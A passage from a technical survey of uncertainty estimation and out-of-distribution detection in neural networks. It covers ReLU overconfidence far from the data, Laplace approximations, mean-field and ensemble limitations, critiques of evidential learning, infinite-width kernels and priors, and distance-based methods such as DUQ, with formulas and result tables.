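| Confident agreement | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0 |

As with the Dirichlet distributions earlier, only mutual information distinguishes the even split from the confident disagreement. For the disagreement, it is close to its maximum, which is ln M for an ensemble of M members.

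*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines a family of disagreement scores based on different losses. The log loss gives mutual information. The score from the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, ignores any disagreement that doesn't change the top class. If three members give the same class 0.98, 0.6 and 0.4, and split the remainder evenly among the other classes, the zero-one score is zero, while the mutual information is 0.16. In the paper's experiments, the zero-one score worked best for choosing which examples to label next, and mutual information worked best for detecting OOD inputs.

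None of these scores helps detect an OOD input when the predictions for it are confident and agree. If a familiar input and an OOD input both produce the last row of the table, their outputs are identical, so no function of the outputs can distinguish them. The main question for these methods is therefore when a network, or a whole set of networks, will be confident about an input unlike its training data.

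### Confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary

In a standard classifier, the logit of class k is the inner product of the features h(x) with a weight vector βₖ. Liu and colleagues point out that the confidence of such a classifier depends on an input's distance from the decision boundaries, where two classes tie, and not on its distance from the training data. An input far from both the training data and the boundaries therefore gets a confident prediction.

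With ReLU units, which output max(0, z), this has an extreme consequence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. The argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
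2. If an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, the ray αx crosses finitely many regions and then stays in one of them for good.
3. In that last region each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and softmax gives the top class a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the logits of three classes in the last region are 0.3α, 0.1α and 0. The top class's probability is 0.39 at α = 1, 0.84 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. The theorem only requires that no region has two classes with exactly the same slopes, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

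Rescaling the outputs does not help. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the logits by a constant T. With T = 10, the example still reaches 0.99995, but at α = 500 instead of 50. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the confidence is high. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a network built from radial basis functions, which decay with distance from the training points, predicts nearly equal class probabilities far from those points, as a GP with an RBF kernel does.

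The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. The weaker point about boundaries still applies to images, as does the observation by Hein and colleagues that a search near random noise images can find ones with high confidence. The theorem itself is a concern for tabular data or sensor readings, which can be far outside the usual range.

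Hein and colleagues' remedy is to fill half of each training batch with noise images and use a loss that penalises confidence on them, including at the most confident point in a small neighbourhood of each one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that, for a ReLU network, this class eventually dominates the original ones far from the data.

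### How much a Gaussian on the last layer repairs

A Bayesian treatment can reduce overconfidence with less computation. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies the *Laplace approximation*, which turns a trained network into a Bayesian one. It uses the trained weights as the mean of a Gaussian and takes the covariance from the curvature of the loss around them. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves, that weight gets a large variance. The last-layer version keeps the weights of all earlier layers fixed.

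For two classes, let φ be the features, μ the trained last-layer weights and Σ their covariance. The logit then has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ, and the probability of one class is approximately

σ( μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The denominator is never negative, so the predicted class stays the same and only the confidence falls. Far along a ray, the mean of the logit grows in proportion to α. So does its standard deviation, and the ratio settles at a constant. The confidence therefore approaches a limit below 1.

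That limit can still be high. If the mean grows as fast as the standard deviation, the confidence settles at 0.83, and if it grows four times as fast, at 0.998. Kristiadi and colleagues proved the result only for two classes and used experiments to test larger problems. They made OOD inputs by multiplying images of uniform noise by 2,000. The table shows the AUROC of the confidence score for an ordinary network, for the last-layer approximation, and for a more detailed approximation that covers all layers.

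| Training data | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace (Kronecker-factored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| SVHN | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

The ordinary network ranks nearly all the noise as more familiar than real test images. The last-layer approximation corrects this on three datasets but fails on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise was 99.9%. The researchers also gave the method an advantage by choosing the prior variance of the weights, which controls how far the confidence falls, partly based on how uncertain the network was on (unscaled) noise images.

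On real OOD images the gains were small. For a CIFAR-10 network tested against SVHN photographs of house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964. A small gain is expected because the theorem is about inputs very far along a ray, and these photographs are not that far out. But the repair adds little computing time. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the all-layer approximation.

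The follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. This limits the growth of the output variance to α², just enough for the standard deviation to grow as fast as the mean. A network with infinitely many ReLU units, placed at regular intervals, becomes a Gaussian process whose variance grows as α³. Adding this process to the output of a trained Bayesian network leaves the mean unchanged and moves the predicted class probabilities towards equality far from the training data, for any number of classes.

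The fix no longer relies on outputs alone, because the variance it adds depends on the input's position. In one dimension, this variance is proportional to |x|³, so it grows with distance from the origin, where the method assumes the data lie. An empty region near the origin, such as the middle of a ring of data, gets almost no extra uncertainty.

### Too little uncertainty between clusters

MFVI also estimates uncertainty poorly in empty regions between data points. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained small networks on two separate clusters of points from a sine wave. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes much closer to the exact posterior, gave low uncertainty at the clusters and higher uncertainty in the gap. MFVI gave error bars of about the same size in both places with the same network, so the fault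 lies in its approximation to the posterior.

The cause is the independence of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and fixed input weights, the variance of the output is

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] φᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

where φᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, wᵢ is its output weight and b is the bias. The square of a ReLU unit is a convex function of x, and a sum of convex functions is convex. A convex function cannot have a bump in the middle, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at the two points. If the network is certain at both clusters, it must be certain between them.

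An example constructed for this report shows what the correlations would do. A network has three hidden units, ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), with output weights c, −2c and c, where c is a standard Gaussian variable. Its function is a tent of random height c between −1 and +1, and zero everywhere else. If −1 and +1 are training inputs, this is ideal behaviour for a Bayesian network. A second network has the same hidden units and the same variances for its three output weights, but the weights are independent.

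| Input | Variance with correlated weights | Variance with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |

When the weights are correlated, their changes cancel at the training points. Without the correlations, the same weight variances ruin the fit at +1, and MFVI can restore it only by shrinking them. However it shrinks them, the output variance at 0 in this network is at most a quarter of the output variance at +1, so the uncertainty in the gap disappears too.

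Monte Carlo dropout has the same problem. When dropout is applied to a single hidden layer, each unit is dropped independently, so the variance is again a weighted sum of squared ReLU outputs. The weight on each unit depends on the dropout rate, which the designer sets in advance. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested both methods on pairs of clusters in five dimensions and found that they were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

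Standard benchmarks don't reveal this failure because their test points are drawn at random from the whole dataset, which leaves no gaps in the training data. Foong and colleagues instead sorted real regression datasets by one input variable at a time and held out the middle third. On two of the datasets, covering energy use and naval engines, MFVI did about as badly as a non-Bayesian network, whose log likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats worse than that of a Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation covered all the layers and used a linearised version of the network. It is feasible only for small networks because it requires inverting a matrix with one row per weight.

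Researchers disagree about how far this result extends to deeper networks. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that depth removes the restriction, and shows a mean-field network with three hidden layers that becomes more uncertain in a gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does. The 2019 study of expressiveness supports this in theory by proving that wide enough mean-field networks with more than one hidden layer can represent any pattern of means and variances. In its experiments, however, the trained deeper networks still had too little uncertainty in the gap. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) stresses that the theorem for a single hidden layer also has important caveats. Convexity is therefore no longer the obstacle for deep networks, but it is unclear whether training finds solutions with enough uncertainty, and the evidence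 from small regression problems is mixed.

### Ensemble members that extrapolate alike

A deep ensemble does not assume that the weights are independent, so it can have low uncertainty at two clusters of training data and high uncertainty between them. But training does not push the members to disagree outside the data, because they share an architecture, training examples and a loss that is computed only on those examples. Their disagreement on other inputs is a by-product of their random starting weights.

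Suppose the brightest voxels in a set of healthy brain scans are always fluid. Each of five networks could learn to label bright voxels as fluid, because that rule is simple and works. If a tumour is also bright, all five will label it as fluid with high confidence, and the mutual information will be close to zero. Adding more networks will not help if they learn the same rule.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues makes this more precise for ReLU networks. Far enough along a ray, almost every member gives a single class a probability close to 1. The average entropy of the individual predictions then approaches 0, and the mutual information approaches the entropy of the members' split among the classes. If all five members favour the same class, the score is 0, the same as for the most clear-cut training image. If they split four to one, it is 0.50. Moving ten times further out changes neither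 score. The score can therefore be high far from the data, but it is not distance-aware.

### Giving the outputs a way to express "none of these"

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. *One-vs-all* training removes this constraint by using a separate yes-or-no network for each class. Their probabilities need not sum to one, so all of them can be low. One way to combine them with an ordinary classifier is to multiply each softmax probability by the matching yes-or-no probability. If softmax gives a class 0.98 and that class's network gives 0.05, the combined score is 0.049.

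*One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification* (2020) revived the one-vs-all approach for OOD detection. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on street-sign digits, it gave more of the digits a low score than a deep ensemble or the maximum softmax probability did. The method needs one extra network per class, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. It also relies on generalisation, because a "cat" network learns what to reject only from dogs, trucks and the other known classes. If it is a ReLU network, its single logit is eventually linear along any ray, so the probability of "cat" tends to 0 or 1 far from the data, and training does not determine which.

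Dirichlet networks, whose output distribution should be flat for an unfamiliar input, aim for the same flexibility in one pass. *Evidential deep learning* trains such a network on ordinary labelled data. In the version that Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, describe, the network converts each logit into a non-negative amount of evidence, and then computes

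αₖ = max(0, fₖ) + 1,  S = Σₖ αₖ,  uncertainty = C / S

where C is the number of classes. With three classes and no evidence at all, the Dirichlet is flat and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 99 for every class, the input is ambiguous but familiar, and the uncertainty is 0.01.

The formula relies on unfamiliar inputs producing little evidence, but training doesn't enforce this because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs. It fails for the logits in the earlier example, 0.3α, 0.1α and 0, where the uncertainty falls from 0.88 at α = 1 to 0.13 at α = 50 and below 0.01 at α = 1,000. If the logits fell along the ray instead, the uncertainty would rise to 1 and stay there. Which of these happens depends on the slopes of the logits in a region without data. Prior networks, the Dirichlet networks of Malinin and Gales, address this by training on stand-in OOD examples with a flat Dirichlet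 as the target. This constrains the output near the stand-ins, but not for inputs unlike both the stand-ins and the training data.

### The case against evidential learning

A more basic objection is that the evidential loss gives the wrong spread even on familiar data. A common loss is the expected squared error between the label y, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class, and a probability vector μ drawn from the Dirichlet. If the Dirichlet has mean m, the loss is

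E‖y − μ‖² = ‖y − m‖² + Σₖ mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (S + 1)

Only the second term depends on S, and it always falls as S grows. For a fair coin with m = (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.667 at S = 2 and 0.502 at S = 200. The best Dirichlet is therefore infinitely sharp whether the network was trained on ten examples of a kind of input or ten thousand, although a measure of missing knowledge should be larger with ten.

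In practice, penalizing sharp distributions or stopping training early keeps S from growing without limit, but the spread then depends on those choices as well as on the data. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found identifiability and convergence problems in losses of this kind and concluded that the resulting uncertainty is only relative. A value of 0.3 may mean more uncertainty than 0.2 from the same network, but neither value has a fixed meaning.

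*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports that mistakes in the proofs of an earlier critique invalidate some of its main arguments, though it credits that critique with starting the theoretical study of the subject. The squared-error calculation does not depend on those proofs because it follows directly from the variance of a Dirichlet distribution.

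Defenders of the method now tend to make a more modest claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to user clicks, accepts that in theory its training does not converge on a distribution of the right shape, but defends the method as a useful heuristic when combined with early stopping and a term that rewards spread. A detector only has to rank inputs, so a relative score could be enough. Brosch and colleagues had some success with this on street scenes, where they replaced the squared error with losses based on the Wasserstein distance and beat comparable methods on most measures. However, the best loss differed between the two architectures they tried, so a user would have to choose one for each network.

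A broader test was less favourable to Dirichlet methods. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet using the same type of network, with images of textures and wildlife as far-OOD data. Two Dirichlet methods, standard evidential learning and a variant called PostNet, were among the worst.

### Why ensembles are hard to beat

In the same test, deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network. On the benchmark's selective prediction task, where a model may decline to classify the inputs it is most likely to get wrong, the single network was highly competitive. The ensembles' extra predictions therefore helped more with detecting unfamiliar inputs than with detecting errors on familiar ones, as the theory of mutual information would suggest.

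Ensembles also need no distance metric, because the detector only compares the members' predictions. The members learn whatever features the task requires, and the architecture and training procedure stay the same. An organisation that already has a working classifier can build an ensemble by training four more copies. The last-layer Laplace approximation doesn't require these extra training runs, because it works on a network that someone else has already trained.

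Liu and colleagues developed their distance-aware network largely because the memory and prediction time that ensembles require limit their use in large real-time systems. They describe its uncertainty estimates only as "competitive with" those of a deep ensemble, even though the ensemble has no mechanism for measuring distance.

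## Why exact Bayesian inference can still miss unfamiliar inputs

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that even the exact posterior of a common network can be confident about inputs unlike its training data. D'Angelo and Henning extend the argument in a longer paper. If they are right, bad approximation of the posterior is not the only reason Bayesian networks miss unfamiliar inputs. Approximation still matters, because mean-field networks have too little uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of data, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives more uncertainty there with the same network.

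### A model with two hypotheses

One thought experiment uses a model class with only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g over a limited range of inputs. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty about the function remains, inside that range or outside it.

Suppose, for example, that g and h differ by 1 everywhere and are equally probable at first, and that the label noise has variance 1. After 20 observations, the posterior probability of h is typically about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. The variance of the function value is then also about 0.00005 at every input, however far from the data. This uncertainty therefore can't be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, even though the inference is exact and the model is correct.

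Although wide neural networks can approximate almost any function, their uncertainty will be high away from the training data only if the prior gives weight to functions that agree on that data and disagree elsewhere. Bayes' rule doesn't supply such a prior, because it only reweights functions by how well they fit the training labels.

Papers that introduce a new approximation to the posterior often test it on OOD detection, as if a higher AUROC meant a better approximation. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this inference holds only if the exact posterior is known to do well on the same task.

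### The kernel of an infinitely wide network

Exact inference is intractable for ordinary networks but possible for infinitely wide ones. If a network has one hidden layer of H units, and its output weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance σ_w²/H, then its output is a sum of H independent terms plus a bias. As H grows, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian, so the network becomes a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved this in 1996, and later work extended it to deeper networks.

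The architecture and the prior variances fix the kernel. For inputs with d dimensions, a bias variance of σ_b² and ReLU units, it is

k⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² xᵀx′/d

k¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k⁰(x, x) k⁰(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

cos θ = k⁰(x, x′) / √(k⁰(x, x) k⁰(x′, x′))

Here θ is the angle between the two inputs, with the bias counted as an extra coordinate. The kernel for each further hidden layer comes from repeating the last two lines with the previous layer's kernel in place of k⁰.

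An RBF kernel makes the posterior variance behave roughly like a constant minus the density of the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why this analogy fails for the ReLU kernel. One is that the prior variance is not constant. Setting x′ = x makes θ zero and the bracket π, which leaves

k¹(x, x) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2)(σ_b² + σ_w²‖x‖²/d)

The prior variance therefore grows with the squared length of the input. In one dimension with σ_b² = σ_w² = 1, it is 1.5 at the origin and 6 at x = 3.

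The other reason is that kernel values do not track distance. D'Angelo and Henning observed this by plotting kernel values against the distances between training points. It also follows from the formula, which depends on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them. With the same settings, the kernel value is 1.32 between −1 and +1 and 3.02 between 1 and 3, although both pairs are two units apart. The value between 0 and 1 is 1.53, which is higher than the 1.50 between 0 and itself.

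The earlier two-point example shows the effect on the posterior. The training inputs are still −1 and +1, but the labels now have a noise variance of 0.5. The numbers are an original calculation.

| Input | RBF prior variance | RBF posterior variance | ReLU prior variance | ReLU posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| −1 or +1 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.99 |
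| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 6 | 2.29 |

With the ReLU kernel, the empty midpoint has a lower variance than the training inputs, so no threshold can flag the midpoint without also flagging the data. This depends on the noise, and with a noise variance of 0.1 the midpoint is slightly more uncertain than the training inputs (0.12 against 0.09). Further out, the ReLU variance keeps growing because the prior variance does, so this model would easily flag an input of 3.

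### Clusters, rings and finite networks

D'Angelo and Henning tested the kernels on two-dimensional data. They drew 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and treated the labels as regression targets so that the GP posterior would be exact. Their uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the function value, which excludes label noise. The RBF kernel gave low uncertainty at the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide ReLU network with two hidden layers fitted the labels well, but its uncertainty did not reflect where the training points were.

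They then ran HMC on finite networks with layers of 5 or 100 units, using five chains of 5,000 steps each. The uncertainty maps resembled those of the corresponding infinite networks even at moderate widths. In another test, with 50 points on two concentric rings, ReLU networks had low uncertainty in the empty centre and between the rings, while an RBF kernel or a network of radial basis functions had high uncertainty in both places.

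The problem therefore lies in the choice of architecture and prior, and a different activation function can fix it, at least in two dimensions. With cosine units and one hidden layer, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) [exp(−σ_w²‖x − x′‖²/2d) + exp(−σ_w²‖x + x′‖²/2d − 2σ_b²)]

The first exponential is an RBF kernel. The second adds similarity between x and its mirror image −x, but it shrinks quickly as the inputs move away from the origin. When both variances are 1, the prior variance is 1.57 at the origin and approaches 1.5 far away, so it is nearly constant. On the two clusters, the cosine network's uncertainty looked the same as the RBF kernel's.

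Radial units also work, but their prior variance and uncertainty both fade far from the origin because their kernel includes a factor exp(−‖x‖²/2σ_m²) for each input. A wider prior over the centres of the units increases σ_m, so the fading starts farther out.

The prior over the weights also matters. In a one-dimensional test, D'Angelo and Henning used the same network with two priors, one whose variance shrinks as the layer gets wider and one whose variance does not. The network fitted the data well under both priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different.

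These experiments give convincing evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how often it matters in practice. The comparisons are visual, and Henning and colleagues acknowledge that computational demands limited them to low-dimensional problems.

### Results on images

For images, D'Angelo and Henning used Split-MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs. They had already found that no RBF lengthscale separates all test digits from all outliers on these pairs. An infinitely wide ReLU network also failed to separate them. Its highest uncertainty on a test digit was much higher than its lowest uncertainty on a picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They also searched two-dimensional slices of the image space for the point of lowest uncertainty and found images that barely looked like digits.

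The extreme cases look worse than the averages. The table shows results for some of the kernels, averaged over the five pairs. "Other digits" means the eight digits the model was not trained on.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, lengthscale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, lengthscale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, lengthscale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
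| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 1 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The ReLU kernel has no density analogy to justify it, yet it detects clothing better than any of the RBF kernels. This may be because clothes fill more of the frame than digits do, so their images are longer vectors and have a higher prior variance. If so, the kernel would do worse on outliers with few bright pixels, and its AUROC is in fact much lower on the other digits. A kernel without a theoretical justification can therefore score well on one set of outliers, but that score is weak evidence of how well it will detect others.

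D'Angelo and Henning propose testing a detector by sampling inputs from regions where its uncertainty is low and checking whether they look like the training data. This test doesn't require choosing outliers. On Split-MNIST, neither the RBF nor the ReLU kernel would pass it.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports a much larger experiment, using HMC on a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The experiment took as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. The table gives the AUROC against two sets of OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector measures distances between features.

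| OOD images | HMC | Deep ensemble | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

HMC improved on the ensemble by at most 0.03, while the Mahalanobis detector beat HMC by 0.11 on the street-sign digits. This supports the view that better inference is not enough, with two reservations. First, the HMC score was the top class probability of the averaged prediction, which mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Using disagreement between the samples instead might have done better or worse. Second, the sampling was not quite exact. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence check, but some weights clearly had not converged.

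### Does better generalisation cost detection?

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a good prior for prediction can be a bad one for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They compared an RBF kernel with a periodic one on 35 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on held-out data, 0.014 against 0.029, although both figures varied a lot between runs. It also had a higher marginal likelihood, a common criterion for choosing between models. But as with any periodic kernel, its uncertainty stays low however far an input is from the data.

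They connect this to a general result, the PAC-Bayes bound, which gives an upper limit on the expected test loss that holds with high probability. Making the bound as tight as possible means minimising

N β R + KL(posterior ‖ prior)

where N is the number of training points, R is the average training loss and β is a constant. The KL term is small if the prior is already concentrated on functions like those the data support. Detecting OOD inputs, on the other hand, needs a prior with many functions that disagree outside the data. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that the two aims can conflict.

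The conflict arises because the periodic kernel imposes the same structure on every input, including those far outside the data. The bound itself does not create the conflict. For a GP, the KL divergence between posterior and prior depends only on the function's values at the training inputs, because the data change the rest of the function only through those values. Two priors that agree at the training inputs therefore have the same bound, however much they differ elsewhere.

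Multiplying the periodic kernel by an RBF kernel with a lengthscale of 20 can avoid most of this problem. Points one period apart keep 95% of their correlation, so the model can still combine the two cycles in the data. At a distance of 60 from the nearest training point, the RBF factor is about 0.01 and the variance is close to its prior value. The user has to choose the second lengthscale, but loses little accuracy within the range of the data.

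The Split-MNIST results also show no consistent trade-off between accuracy and detection. The ReLU kernel has the lowest accuracy in the table and the best AUROC on clothing, which fits a trade-off. But the RBF kernel with a lengthscale of 1 is worse than those with longer lengthscales in both accuracy and AUROC, and the accuracies differ by less than they vary across the five tasks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, HMC was more accurate than the deep ensemble and slightly better at detection.

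The trade-off is harder to avoid when a model has to make good predictions outside the training distribution. If the sine wave continues, the periodic model's confidence at x = 100 is justified, even though the input is OOD. A single uncertainty score cannot be both low because the prediction is reliable and high because the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly argues that, for ordinary classifiers, detectors based on features or logits test whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from another distribution.

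*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) claims to resolve the conflict between detecting shifted inputs and classifying them correctly by using two separate scores. It uses the decomposition of Malinin and Gales to train a network whose distributional uncertainty can be high while its overall uncertainty stays low. The network could then flag a photograph in an unfamiliar style and still classify it with confidence. This doesn't contradict the periodic example, where a single score, the posterior variance, has to serve both purposes.

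### Bayesian classifiers with little training data

The case against Bayesian detectors is weaker when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained Bayesian and ordinary versions of a small image network on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits. They tested both on images of clothes and three kinds of written characters. The table shows the AUROC averaged over these four test sets, using the entropy of the prediction as the score. The Bayesian network's prediction is averaged over 500 samples of its weights.

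| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.468 | 0.858 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.794 | 0.956 |

With 500 images, the ordinary network is a poor baseline because it is much less accurate than the Bayesian network and its detection is below chance. With 5,000 images, the two are almost equally accurate, and the Bayesian network still has a large advantage in detection. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, the detection advantage nearly disappears, at 0.912 against 0.905.

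However, the study uses mean-field variational inference instead of the exact posterior, and in the MNIST experiments it multiplies the penalty for moving away from the prior by 0.1. The results show that averaging over weights can help in practice, which is consistent with the claim that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee that it will.

Mutual information, which should be the better score in theory, averaged only 0.687 on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior, since mutual information did much better on MNIST with a more flexible prior. The two experiments also differ in dataset, architecture and pretraining, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the prior.

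Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, suggests a different cause, that softmax hides disagreement between the sampled networks. Suppose three networks assign the top class logits of 20, 10 and 8, and all assign 0 to the two other classes. All three top-class probabilities exceed 0.999, so the mutual information is almost zero although the logits differ greatly. One of the proposed scores is 1/Σηᵢ², where ηᵢ is network i's top-class logit divided by the sum of these logits over all M networks. The score is M when these logits are equal and falls towards 1 when one dominates. In the example, M is 3 and the score is 2.56.

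The new scores clearly outperformed mutual information in many tests but only matched the entropy of the averaged prediction. For CIFAR-10, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 at test time to make the samples vary more, so part of the variation those scores depend on comes from this manual adjustment rather than the fitted posterior.

### Priors that specify the function or the distance

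If the prior is the problem, one remedy is to choose the prior over functions directly. The Ridgelet prior, which Matsubara, Oates and Briol proposed in 2021, adjusts the distribution over the weights so that the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen GP, such as one with an RBF kernel.

However, the method matches the GP only on a region of inputs that the user selects. D'Angelo and Henning show that random functions from a network with 3,000 hidden units look like draws from the GP inside this region and behave differently outside it. Choosing a region that covers the possible outliers is impractical for images, because even if every MNIST pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible images. D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing the region to training on stand-in OOD examples, which also requires guessing what the outliers will look like.

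The infinite-width kernels don't have this limitation because their formulas apply to every input. They may also work better on learned features than on pixels. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) put an infinitely wide final layer on a pretrained network, and report competitive accuracy and better calibration than with a finite-width final layer. This suggests that infinite-width priors could still be useful for uncertainty estimation, although good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection.

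Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, build distance into the prior over the weights. For a new input x*, every weight has the prior

N(0, (σ₀ + e^φ d₀(x*))²)

where d₀(x*) is the distance from x* to the nearest training input, measured in the last hidden layer, and φ sets how strongly distance matters. The distance is zero for the training inputs, so training uses an ordinary prior with standard deviation σ₀ and produces an ordinary posterior.

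At prediction time, the method reuses samples from that posterior and reweights them by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. The new prior is wider when x* is far from the data, which makes large weights more plausible, so sampled networks with large weights count for more. To set φ, the researchers took validation images the network had misclassified and pushed its predictions for them towards equal probability for every class. They found that such images tend to lie far from the training data.

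The method helped most when the original network was overconfident. AUROC rose from 0.703 to 0.997 for networks trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits, and from 0.879 to 0.963 for MNIST networks tested on clothing. For CIFAR-10 networks, it barely changed on CIFAR-100 and fell from 0.967 to 0.952 on street-sign digits. Part of these differences may come from the choice of score, since the researchers used confidence for their method and entropy for the original network.

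A prior that changes with each test input no longer describes a fixed belief about the function, and Detommaso and colleagues note that predicting several inputs together gives different results from predicting them one at a time. Reweighting the sampled networks also cannot create disagreement among them. If every sampled network gives a class a probability of 0.98, so does any weighted average.

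The success of Detommaso and colleagues' method does little to rebut D'Angelo and Henning, because the extra uncertainty comes from a distance that the researchers added to the model. The method also depends on the last hidden layer keeping unfamiliar inputs away from the training data. Detommaso and colleagues do not establish how well it works when the network maps both to the same features.

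## Distances measured in the last layer

Detommaso and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer, but they still had to sample many networks. Other methods estimate uncertainty from the same kind of distance with one network and one pass per input. They keep an ordinary feature extractor, such as a residual network (ResNet), and change how the model uses the extracted features h(x).

These methods work only if OOD inputs get features unlike those of the training data, and most of them constrain the hidden layers to encourage this. Even with ideal features, each method has to summarise the training features in a compact form, such as one point per class, and it will miss an OOD input whose features fit that summary.

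### One centroid per class

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It removes the softmax layer and gives each class c a point e_c, called its centroid. For an input x it computes

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

where W_c is a learned matrix for class c, n is the number of coordinates in a centroid and σ is a lengthscale. K_c is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and that largest value is also the OOD score, with low values flagged. Unlike softmax probabilities, the K_c can all be small at once.

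The training loss treats each class as a yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ_c [y_c ln K_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − K_c)]

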